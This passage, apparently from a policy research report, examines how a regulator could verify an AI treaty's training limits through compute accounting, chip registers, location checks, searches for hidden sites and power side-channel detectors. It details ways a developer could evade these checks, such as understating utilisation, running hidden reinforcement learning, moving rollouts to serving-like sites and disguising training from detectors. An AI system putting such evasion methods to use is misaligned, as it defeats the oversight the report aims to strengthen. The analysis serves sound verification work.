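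These formulas are approximate and give a range of answers even for a well-documented model. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual rule. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives 2.9 × 10^24 using a different method. Scher and colleagues cite about 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made from V3 with comparatively little extra training. The usual rule is inexact partly because it leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. The regulator and the developer could avoid most of these discrepancies by agreeing on one program to count the operations in the filed code.

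### Reconciling operations with chip-hours

Inspectors then have to check that the declared operations account for the time the chips spent working. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the standard conversion:

chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

For the example run this is 10^26 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 × 3,600), or 70.2 million chip-hours.

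Utilisation is the least reliable term. Inspectors can count the chips, check how long the run lasted and calculate the FLOP from the architecture and the data, but a developer who supplies the utilisation figure could choose whatever value makes the two sides agree. Inspectors therefore need to measure utilisation themselves, which they could do by running the filed code on the cluster for a few hours and timing it. At 40% utilisation, the example cluster should process 4.4 million tokens a second, so checkpoints saved six hours apart should be about 95 billion tokens apart.

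The number format also matters because chips work faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. Denain and Wu give a peak speed of 1.513 × 10^15 operations a second for 8-bit arithmetic on NVIDIA's H800, about 1.5 times the 16-bit figure. The H800 is a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower connections. If the developer declared 16-bit arithmetic but used 8-bit and reached 40% of the higher peak, the example run would finish in about 96 days, leaving the other 50 days, or 24 million chip-hours, free for something else.

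The regulator can also check the declared run against electricity use, which does not depend on the developer's logs. Suppose each chip, with its share of the servers, network and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts. The cluster then draws 28 megawatts and uses about 98 gigawatt-hours in 146 days. Much higher consumption would suggest that the developer used more chips or more days than it declared. But total consumption can't show what the chips were doing during declared hours, and a government that owns the utility can alter the readings.

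DeepSeek-V3 shows how well this kind of reconciliation works when nobody is cheating. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours, against a reported 2.8 million, and calls the agreement remarkably good. It is good enough for estimating costs, but an inspector would need a closer match, because the gap of 300,000 chip-hours is twice what DeepSeek used to turn V3 into a reasoning model.

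### How much chip time reinforcement learning needs

That further training is the best-documented case of a large RL effort. DeepSeek reports a total of 147,000 H800-hours, which people often quote as the computing time for R1's reinforcement learning, but R1 itself took only 41,000. An experimental model called R1-Zero took 101,000, and creating example answers for fine-tuning took the remaining 5,000. The figures for the two models match the hardware used, since R1-Zero trained on 512 chips for about 198 hours and R1 trained on the same chips for about 80.

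The whole effort would equal 0.2% of the example run's 70.2 million chip-hours. But the example model has about eight times as many active parameters. If the chip-hours grew in proportion, the same work would take about 1.2 million, or 1.7% of the run. R1's own part of the work would take under 0.5% of the run, and a company that had already learned from an experiment like R1-Zero might need little more than that.

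A developer could hide such a stage by very slightly understating utilisation. Suppose the cluster runs at 40% and the developer reports 39%. At 39%, the declared training would take 72.0 million chip-hours, so the developer books that many, but the work needs only 70.2 million. The remaining 1.8 million chip-hours, 2.5% of the booked time, equal nearly four days on the full cluster and are one and a half times what the scaled-up R1 effort would need.

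RL now makes up a much larger share of some models' training than it did of R1's, but companies measure it so differently that the figures are hard to compare.

| Model | What the figure compares | Size |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Chip-hours after pretraining, including R1-Zero, against V3's pretraining | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | Post-training budget against pretraining cost | Over 10% |
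| Composer 2.5 (May 2026) | Further training and RL as a share of all compute | About 85% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (October 2026) | RL operations against pretraining operations | Roughly 0.4% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (October 2026) | RL cost against estimated pretraining cost | 6% to 29% |

The R1 percentage uses the research group Epoch AI's estimate that V3's pretraining took 2.66 million chip-hours, and the V3.2 figure is from *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says the company built this coding model from Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot had already trained. The 85% is less certain because it comes second-hand from Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, which attributes it to a launch graphic. It also includes training other than RL.

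The two MiMo rows describe the same training, but the difference between them is very important for verification. Xiaomi used 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens in each RL step and its chart shows 30 steps, so the stage used about 96 billion tokens. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, that is 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP, compared with 7.6 × 10^24 for pretraining. The formula omits grading and long-range attention, but even three times this figure would be only about 1% of pretraining compute. Yet Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on the stage. It does not report the cost of pretraining, but Denain and Wu's assumptions about chip prices and utilisation imply a cost of about $9 million to $42 million.

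RL takes many chip-hours for the arithmetic it performs because the model writes its answers one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip's capacity idle. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation for pretraining, but for RL they assume 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. A threshold in FLOP therefore makes an RL stage look negligible, whereas counting chip-hours might reveal it.

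RL's share of training compute will probably keep growing. In June 2025 Patel and Kourabi (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, still described the laboratories' spending on RL as generally small compared with pretraining. Their newsletter, SemiAnalysis, later reported that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone had driven 18 months of improvement. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found a similar trend in a controlled experiment on a 20-million-parameter model, where the best share of compute to spend on RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. A model that small is weak evidence about one with 300 billion active parameters, but the result agrees with what companies are doing.

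Larger RL stages should be easier to find, but a developer who cheats may not need one. The developer's model does not have to match the best commercial agent, and R1 was a capable reasoning model at a few per cent of its base model's cost.

### Setting a tolerance

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the general method as compute accounting. A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, inspectors verify the entries, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. They warn that this last step is not trivial.

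For the example run, suppose the developer books the cluster for 160 days, or 76.8 million chip-hours. The main run uses 70.2 million, work repeated after crashes uses 1.4 million, and tests of the model use 0.6 million. Idle or broken chips account for another 3.4 million. That leaves 1.2 million chip-hours unexplained, which is 1.6% of the total but enough for the scaled-up R1 effort.

A regulator cannot expect a developer to account for its computing power perfectly, because training runs fail. Xiaomi's RL runs stopped because of memory errors, a failed cluster-management system, a grading program that became unreachable over the network, and chips that ran out of memory. After a crash, the developer reloads the last checkpoint and repeats the steps since then, which uses chip time without adding to the declared FLOP. The developer can support an entry for this repeated work with saved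 checkpoints and error logs, and inspectors can compare the number of failures with the number on other clusters.

Tests are harder to account for. The model writes answers and a program scores them, which is everything that happens in RL except the weight update. Generating synthetic data looks much the same. The simplest rule would keep both off the cluster during an exempt run, except for a short list of tests with fixed token counts. This would inconvenience the developer somewhat, but it would remove the entries that most resemble RL.

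The tolerance should depend on the smallest violation worth catching. RL at the MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP would take about 560,000 chip-hours at 5% utilisation, or 0.8% of the example run. It would take 0.2% at 20% utilisation and 4% at 1%, so forbidden RL is harder to detect when it uses the chips more efficiently. A tolerance of several per cent would be generous to honest developers but would miss most of what the limit forbids.

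Random variation in daily throughput is easier to deal with than a constant error because it shrinks with averaging. If daily throughput scatters by 2.5% around its average and the days are independent, the average over 146 days is uncertain by about 0.2%. Inspectors could set an alarm at three times that, or 0.6%, and noise would rarely trigger a false accusation. But if the developer misstated the cluster's speed by 2.5% from the first day, that error would remain however long inspectors watched. Inspectors can't reduce it using totals alone, so they would have to check what the chips computed in particular hours, for instance by repeating random parts of the run.

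### Work outside the declared run

Even a perfect account of one cluster would cover only a small part of a large developer's computing. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over later periods. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. The estimates cover only three companies, have wide error bars, and measure spending rather than operations. If the example run were a similar share of its developer's computing, the developer would use between 310 and 730 million chip-hours in all. The scaled-up R1 effort would be less than half a per cent of that.

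Much of an RL stage can also run far from the training cluster. For MiMo-V2.6-Pro, rollouts made up 43.8% of the stage's cost and grading 12.7%, and neither changes any weights. Patel and Kourabi report that at least one laboratory generates synthetic training data on chips left idle when few customers are using its products. If a developer moved rollouts and grading to such chips, the RL work on the declared cluster would fall from 1.7% of the run to about 0.7%.

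DeepSeek's recipe for V3.2 presents a harder problem. The company first used RL to train separate specialist models for mathematics, programming, agentic tasks and other fields, then used the specialists to generate training data for the final model. It found that models trained on this data performed only slightly worse than the specialists, even before any further RL. In an exempt run, a developer could commit to a file of such data in advance and train on it with an ordinary predictive loss. Every figure in the run's account would be correct, but the account would omit the RL used to train the specialists. The filing should therefore name each model that wrote any of the data, and state how the developer trained it and on which chips.

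Patel and Kourabi point out that developers can also continue RL after releasing a model. A record of computing power that ends at the last checkpoint would omit this training. Regulators would need one ledger covering all of a developer's large clusters, kept open for as long as the weights exist, and a register of chips to show that no cluster is missing from it.

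## Finding chips and training runs that nobody declared

A developer can secretly train an agent in another building while the declared example run passes every check. The secret project could start from a copy of the example model. It could then use 1,000 undeclared chips to complete the scaled-up version of DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning, about 1.2 million chip-hours, in 50 days.

Inspectors can search for hidden data centres or account for every chip. Scher and Thiergart recommend both but expect chip tracking to work better. Few companies make the chips, which makes them easier to track, and searches could miss developers who learn to link many ordinary-looking data centres into one.

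### Building a register of chips

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the market for making the most advanced logic chips, the processors at the centre of AI chips. Two or three companies dominate the market for the high-bandwidth memory used with them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and colleagues conclude that monitoring production is feasible, though they note that China is building its own supply chain.

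One draft treaty would require tracking each AI chip from manufacture through testing, packaging and assembly to installation at a declared site. A plant that the treaty's technical body could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Each country would have 120 days to submit a register of its chip clusters, listing the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and network connections, and would have to update it at least every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, wait for approval and let inspectors watch. A broken chip would stay on the register until officials certified its destruction, so an owner could not explain a missing chip by saying it had failed.

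Chips sold before the treaty are harder to trace. Investigators would work through several years of sales records from chip designers and from server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo, and governments could offer to buy chips from owners who came forward. New production may soon far exceed this old stock, but Scher and colleagues still want the old chips counted, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If the register covered 5 million H100-equivalents, an error of 0.4% would be 20,000 chips, enough to repeat the example run.

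Stock audits can confirm that declared chips are still in place. An inspector who checks 300 randomly chosen serial numbers in a hall of 20,000 chips has about a 95% chance of noticing if 200 chips (1%) are missing, but only about a 26% chance if 20 are missing. A complete count is better where the operator will allow it.

A register of owners also leaves out the people who rent chips. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence for overseas data centres that supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. If the rule uses the standard American measure, 12 million points is about 760 H100-equivalents. A customer just under that limit could complete the scaled-up R1 effort in a little over two months. Nvidia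 reportedly now asks "neoclouds", companies that buy its chips and rent them out, for customer lists before it allocates chips. Such lists would help a regulator only if someone combined them, since one customer can rent from several companies.

### Location checks in 2026

The US government does not yet have a register like this even for the chips that American companies export. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told the online magazine AI Frontiers that export officials have no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first sale (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

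The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, is Congress's main attempt to change that. The original version required a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips before export and obliged exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker who had to agree, approved attaching the act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has not yet passed that defence bill, though it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

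The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. The department could choose among several mechanisms, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post whose author disclaims legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so an owner could move chips before the auditors came. The objection is sound, but the department could require unannounced audits in its rules. The act would help officials find chips but not disable them. As CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* points out, under its text the act cannot be read as requiring kill switches.

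The best-developed way to verify a chip's location is to time a signal. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a server at a known place contacts the chip and measures how long it takes to reply with an authenticated identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometres away. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but no signal can travel faster than light. According to Scher and Thiergart, the weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its reply. Anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

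Companies and researchers disagree about whether this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff told him in technical discussions that the company could do it. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, favours timed signals in its September 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips*, with physical inspections to follow up leads. But it warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

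Nvidia has since moved ahead of the law. On 30 November it said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It will also send inspectors to check sites in person, according to Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026). The software covers 100,000 chips, and Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement. CSET estimates that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

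That is usually accurate enough for export control, which only requires knowing what country a chip is in. But an inspector of exempt runs needs to know which building it is in, and a chip 15 miles from its declared hall could pass the check. The act also applies only to chips that leave the United States, so it would not help a regulator find a hidden cluster in Texas or chips that Chinese companies make and use in China.

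### Searching for undeclared sites

When chips are missing from the register, inspectors have to look for where they are running. The table gives Scher and colleagues' judgement of how hard clusters of different sizes would be to find. The electricity figures assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, and the times use the chip-hours calculated earlier for the example run and the scaled-up R1 effort.

| Chips at the site | Electricity | How hard to find | Time to repeat the example run | Time for the scaled-up R1 effort |
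|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | Easy | 29 days | 12 hours |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | Probably fairly easy | 292 days | 5 days |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | Unclear | 8 years | 50 days |
| 100 | 140 kW | Perhaps very hard below this size | 80 years | 16 months |

These are the authors' estimates of what intelligence services could do, not results from a trial in which one team hid chips and another looked for them.

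Electricity use reveals the largest sites. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city and needs large transmission lines, which are visible even in publicly available satellite images. A government could bury the lines, but satellite images would probably show the digging. It could also put the chips in a building that already has a large power supply, so Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminium smelter and desalination plant to check that nobody has converted it. They expect power monitoring to be useful down to about 10,000 chips and useless at 1,000, because a site that size draws no more power than many ordinary industrial buildings.

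Satellite and aerial images can detect slightly smaller sites. Sites with more than 10,000 chips usually have substations, a large footprint and a heat signature from the cooling equipment. The images are some help in finding sites with 1,000 chips, but no help in finding sites with 100.

Purchase records can help find chips in a building of any size. Scher and colleagues rate them as very useful to foreign inspectors even for finding a cluster of 16 chips, because a secret government programme probably bought its chips through a traceable seller at some point. Investigators can also watch smugglers and repair shops. Police can pose as buyers or sellers of unregistered chips, but these stings work mainly against companies and criminals, because inspectors would have trouble running them in another country. Intelligence services can contribute intercepted communications and reports from informants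 and whistleblowers.

All of these methods produce suspicions, which someone then has to check by going inside. A large data centre is unmistakable from inside because of its racks of servers and cooling equipment. The MIRI draft provides for challenge inspections, modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, in which one country demands the inspection of a site it suspects. But inspectors need an address, and for a site with 1,000 chips or fewer, it would probably have to come from records or from a person.

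### The limit of 16 chips

No search could find every chip, so the MIRI draft requires a cluster to be in a declared facility only if it has more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or memory. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast enough connections between them, or work together on a task. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would break the rule by accident.

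Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips to fit their limits on training. They assume that the chips run at 50% utilisation and use 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast as 16-bit. Each chip then performs about 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, and 16 chips perform 1.58 × 10^16.

- 10^22 FLOP ÷ (1.58 × 10^16 per second) = 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
- 10^24 FLOP ÷ (1.58 × 10^16 per second) = 63.2 million seconds, or 2 years

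The owner of a lawful, undeclared cluster could therefore reach the monitoring threshold in about a week, but would need two years to reach the ban threshold. Those assumptions favour an owner who cheats. With the example run's 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, the same cluster would need 18 days to reach the first threshold and five years to reach the second.

The two-year safety margin shrinks as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability have fallen threefold each year. If that continued, the margin would disappear quickly.

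| Years from now | FLOP for what takes 10^24 today | Time on 16 chips | Limit needed to keep a two-year margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years | 16 chips |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months | 5 chips |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days | 2 chips |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | Less than 1 chip |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days | Less than 1 chip |

After about two and a half years, the limit would have to fall below a single H100, and it would soon cover consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the design that language models use, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2.

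They propose restricting research into better training methods, which would hold the margin steady if it worked. An exemption for large predictors makes this harder. Developers of exempt models would have good reason to look for more efficient ways to train them, and a better optimiser or network design for a predictor would probably help someone training an agent too. A treaty with the exemption would therefore need to control what exempt developers publish or lower the 16-chip limit on a schedule.

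### Training spread over many sites

The sizes in the first table apply to single sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centres of, say, 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. Four would match the example run's cluster, but each would draw only 7 megawatts, half as much as the 10,000-chip site that intelligence services could probably find.

Distance makes training slower because the chips have to keep their copies of the model in sync. In the simplest arrangement, each site calculates its own change to the weights and sends it to the others after every step. For 300 billion weights at two bytes each, that is 600 gigabytes. Sending it would take more than three minutes at 25 gigabits a second, the speed at which the MIRI draft starts to treat separate machines as one cluster. The example run's cluster would calculate a step of 60 million tokens in about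 14 seconds, so chips joined by such a connection would spend most of their time waiting.

This is a real obstacle for small clusters in offices and warehouses, but less of one for a government with its own fibre-optic network. Scher and Thiergart also expect better distributed training methods to let many data centres work as a single system. The MIRI draft would restrict research on those methods, and its memory cap makes small clusters less useful. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, while ordinary training of the example model needs at least 4,800 gigabytes, at roughly 16 bytes per weight.

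Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pretraining, because sites that generate and grade rollouts mostly exchange text and occasional new copies of the weights. An inspector who checks only whether a group of small sites could pretrain a large model together could therefore miss sites used to make an agent.

### How many chips are already missing

Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower figure is five times the number of chips in the example run's cluster. CSET calls the diversion of chips indisputable but says its exact volume is unknown.

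Individual cases suggest that at least the lower figure is plausible. Tom's Hardware cited reports in 2025 that Chinese companies had obtained more than $1 billion worth of smuggled Nvidia chips in three months. That would buy about 32,000 H100s at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, though black-market buyers may have paid more per chip and received fewer. AI Frontiers describes a deal in which more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

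Many smuggled chips may be running in ordinary Chinese data centres whose owners hid the purchase from American officials but not from their own government. If China joined a treaty, it could declare these chips. The number that stayed hidden could then be much smaller than the smuggling estimates, which cover chips that escaped American controls. The hidden chips could also include some that no American seller ever handled.

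### Whether a small covert project could matter

Scher and colleagues think verification is practical partly because frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. This holds for training from scratch, since a hidden site with 1,000 chips would need eight years to repeat the example run, and one with 100 chips would need 80. A covert project also needs skilled people, and Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands worldwide could contribute to the relevant research.

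Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) disputes that chips will remain a bottleneck, arguing that better algorithms and a fast-growing grey market have already made them less of one. That is a serious objection to relying on chip controls for decades. Over the next few years, though, even if algorithms improved rapidly, a project with 100 chips would remain far behind a developer with 20,000, because the developer could use the same improvements.

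The exemption weakens the argument much more, because it would give a covert project a valuable model to start from. Under a flat ban, anyone who wanted a new model the size of the example model would have to hide a very large cluster for months to train it. Once a lawful developer has finished the example run, a thief or a government needs only a copy of the weights and a cluster small enough that inspectors might never find it. A good chip register could make a second run as large as the example very hard to hide, but it could not rule out a few weeks of reinforcement learning on a stolen copy.

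## Telling what the chips are doing from power and network signals

Once inspectors have located the chips, they still have to find out what the chips are doing. Operators can falsify their own logs, and few will let a rival government read their code. Researchers have looked for signals that inspectors could record with their own instruments. A clamp around a power cable measures the current one chip draws. A meter on the building's supply measures the total, and a counter on a network link measures how much data passes, even if it is encrypted. Inspectors can take all of these measurements without access to training text, code or weights.

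### What each kind of work looks like from outside

In predictive training, all the chips repeat the same cycle in step. They run a batch of text through the model (the forward pass), calculate how to adjust the weights (the backward pass), exchange the results and update the weights. Power is high while they calculate and lower while they exchange data. Power also drops whenever the developer saves a checkpoint, as *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) shows for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

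Serving users produces a different power pattern. The model first reads the whole prompt at once, which uses the chip heavily, and then writes its answer token by token, which draws less power. Requests arrive at irregular times, so a busy serving cluster's power draw rises and falls without a steady pattern.

Reinforcement learning combines the two. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) surveyed 16 open-source RL libraries and found that they had converged on one layout. One pool of chips generates rollouts, and another updates the weights and regularly sends them to the first. Developers split the work because generation is slow. One H100 running a model with 32 billion weights would take about 3.7 hours to generate 512 rollouts of 32,000 tokens each. In the simpler layout, the same chips alternate between both jobs.

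| Activity | Power | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive training | Regular cycle on all chips together | Very large exchanges at every step |
| Serving users | Irregular, follows the requests | Mostly prompts in and answers out |
| RL on two pools | One pool resembles serving, the other training | Rollouts one way, new weights the other |
| RL on shared chips | Long generation phases alternate with training phases | New weights usually stay inside the machine |

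The closest thing to a measured power signature of RL is in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026), in which NVIDIA engineers recorded chip power during generation, training, weight transfer and waiting. Lowering the chips' clock speeds cut the energy used per training token by up to 28%, with only a 0.4% loss of speed. An honest operator who adopted this method would change the power level of every phase, so a detector would have to rely on the order and timing of the phases. Nobody appears to have built such a detector for RL.

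### Listening to one chip

Detectors exist for the simpler task of telling training from other work. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings at 10 million readings a second. Of these, 680 came from 17 open-weight language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, each run ten times in each of four ways: inference (using the model without changing it), ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA fine-tuning (which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights), and a variant that processes several batches before each update. The other 250 came from 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting, copying memory and sitting idle.

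Their classifier first determines whether the chip is doing AI work and then whether that work is training or inference. It correctly classified 97% of the recordings from models that were not in its training data, compared with 55% for always guessing "training". The weight update is the clearest sign of training, because during it the chip mainly moves data and its current becomes quieter. Accuracy was still about 95% with one reading in 256, so the very fast probe was unnecessary.

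Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways and made another 680 recordings. They "hardened" the detector by training it on disguised examples. The table gives the share of training recordings that each version of the detector caught, as 95% intervals across the 17 models.

| Training recordings | Detector trained on honest work only | Hardened, but new to this disguise | Hardened, but new to this model |
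|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 94–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Easiest disguise | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two intermediate disguises | 74–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Hardest disguise | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| Hardest disguise, with an extra rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

The extra rule looks for the brief dip in current during a weight update. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

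These are good results for one chip in a laboratory. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports consistent results from once-a-second readings of built-in sensors on nine models of NVIDIA chip. The classifier was 98.2% accurate overall, but it caught only 43% to 87% of training under new disguises designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of it. An operator who controls the software can also forge these readings, unless the hardware protects and signs them. An external probe avoids that problem, but someone has to install and guard it.

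### Listening to a whole data centre

A meter on the building's power supply would be much easier to install than a probe on each of the example run's 20,000 chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether such a meter could reveal a large training run in a facility that had declared only inference. They simulated all the power traces. The simulated training follows published measurements, with a cycle about once a second and a drop in power of roughly 30% while chips exchange data. They built the inference part of the simulation themselves and have not checked it against real recordings.

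Their detector looks for the training cycle and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, it found 96% or more of undisguised runs in five-minute recordings, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. That rate would produce about three false alarms a day at an innocent site, so they also combined the recordings over longer periods. Only one of the eight kinds of disguise they tried often hid training. The strongest form of this disguise hid training in 73% of five-minute recordings, but the detector still caught 87% of such runs within a day, at a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. In a trial on a very small model, this disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to reach the same result.

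The search covers cycles that repeat between 0.3 and 1.7 times a second, but the largest runs may cycle more slowly. Scher and Thiergart's figures for Llama 3.1 imply a training step every 6.2 seconds, and each step of the example run would take about 14 seconds. Unless exchanges within each step produce a faster cycle, inspectors would have to search for slower ones, which requires longer recordings.

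A regular pattern also does not prove that the chips are training. Several detectors were tested on five simulated loads that involved no training, including inference requests sent at regular intervals and a power controller that switched on and off. Every detector labelled at least 97% of these recordings as training. Inference can also be regular without any intent to deceive, such as when a large batch of test questions is run overnight.

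### Neither study tested RL

Neither study treats RL as a separate class, and neither does Rahman and Tajdari's list of workloads. Gargiulo and Kulp's "inference" consisted entirely of reading prompts, so their data included no examples of a model writing an answer token by token, which takes up most of the time in RL. Kimpson and colleagues modelled training in which all the chips run synchronously, whereas the two pools in RL often run asynchronously.

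Both studies are also about detecting training hidden behind declared inference, whereas an inspector of the exempt example run would be looking for rollouts generated alongside declared training. The natural approach would be to reverse the detector so that it raises an alarm when the training cycle stops. If the regulator has barred tests and synthetic data from the cluster, as the accounting rules would suggest, long stretches of text generation there would have no innocent explanation.

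How well this works depends on where the meters are. The scaled-up R1 effort would occupy all 20,000 chips for 60 hours, and a break that long in a 146-day rhythm should be easy to see. But 600 chips could do the same work in 83 days while the rest carried on training. They would account for only 3% of the building's load, so inspectors would need meters on individual racks. Nobody has tested this approach, even in simulation. Total power is little help in finding the extra work, because different operations use very different amounts of energy. In the worst case measured in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a power reading could not rule out hidden work greater than the machine's whole declared capacity.

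### Why a training signal does not identify the objective

Even a perfect detector of training would not show what the developer was training the model to do. RL and prediction training use the same forward pass, backward pass and weight update. RL also multiplies each answer's update by its reward, but this does not visibly change power use.

An outside sensor might recognise when a model is learning from text it has just written. This pattern overlaps only partly with forbidden training. Preference optimisation, training a Decision Transformer, and training on a saved file of the model's own successful answers would all look like ordinary prediction, because none of them requires the model to generate text during the run.

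The pattern can also come from work that consequence-invariance would permit, such as training a reasoning component with a GFlowNet. Similarly, Hugging Face says its whole survey of RL systems applies equally to distillation in which a small model writes text and a larger one scores it. A regulator that allowed such methods during an exempt run would therefore lose most of the pattern's value as evidence. If it banned all generation on the cluster, inspectors could treat the pattern as a violation without working out the training objective.

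### Rollouts that look like customer service

A ban of this kind covers only the declared cluster. In the conference talk *Taking Reinforcement Learning Cross Datacenter* (Jiang, 2026), an engineer at the cloud company Modal calls rollout generation "a fleet of serving jobs" and describes how to spread it across other regions and providers. The sites that generate rollouts exchange no gradients with one another. Each receives a version of the model and sends back text with some accompanying data. From outside, such a site looks almost the same as one serving paying customers.

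Rollout generation might differ slightly from public service, since it often produces many answers to the same prompt and its demand need not fall at night. But companies that test models or produce synthetic data have similar usage patterns. The best clue is how often the model changes. A public service might keep the same weights for weeks, while a rollout site needs new ones after every update or every few updates.

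Until recently, those deliveries would have been hard to miss, because sending all 600 gigabytes of the example model's weights every few minutes would fill a fast connection. Engineers have since found ways to send far less data.

The saving comes from rounding. The training pool keeps a 32-bit copy of each weight, while the generating pool uses a copy rounded to 16 bits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, calculate that the 16-bit value changes only when a weight moves by roughly 1/256 of its size. For a weight of 0.01, that is about 0.00004. A typical RL step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so it would take around 13 steps in the same direction to change the 16-bit value. At any one step, about 99% of the 16-bit weights stay unchanged.

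The training pool can therefore send only the values that changed, and the generating pool can rebuild the full model without error. For a model of 7 billion weights, this cut each delivery from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes, and cut the connection speed needed to keep the chips 90% busy from about 20 gigabits a second to 0.2. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, found similar results under five RL set-ups, with 0.6% to 0.7% of the weights changing per update. Across models of 8 to 671 billion weights, their deliveries shrank by a factor of 60 to 101.

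These results depend on small steps and on Adam, the optimiser that most developers have used. Jiang says that Moonshot and DeepSeek are adopting another optimiser, Muon, and that nobody yet knows whether it also changes so few weights.

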